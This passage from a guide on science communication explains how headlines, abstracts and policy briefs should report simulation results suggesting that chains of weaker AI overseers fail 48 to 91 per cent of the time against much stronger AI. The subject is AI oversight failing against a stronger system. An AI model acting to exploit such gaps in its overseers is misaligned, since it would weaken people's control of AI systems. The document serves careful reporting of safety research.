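### Headlines, abstracts and policy briefs

A headline is too short to include these conditions, so it should leave out the percentage. It should still make clear that the result comes from a simulation and that the opponent is much stronger than the overseer, as in "AI overseers would often fail against much stronger AI, simulations suggest." An editor who insists on a number should give the whole range, not just the Wargames result.

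An abstract can include every result and the assumptions that matter most. The abstract by Engels and colleagues gives all four success rates and the 400-point gap, but it introduces the rates with "we find", which makes them sound like measurements. Changing "find" to "project" and adding "assuming that linear trends continue beyond the 274-point range tested and that steps are independent" would correct this.

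A policy brief should start with the decision and cover all six items, with technical details in an appendix. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both the chance of a bad outcome and the chance of avoiding it, since people react differently to each. A brief on the MIT results could read:

> Companies that plan to use AI systems to supervise stronger ones should first show that this works at the gap in ability they expect. Researchers project that a chain of overseers would fail 48 to 91 per cent of the time in four simplified games. These projections go beyond the models tested and could be too high or too low. They apply to one use of one chain, not to a year of operation or to society's overall risk of losing control of AI. They should not be used as a legal limit. Testing existing overseers against each new model would show whether the trends continue.
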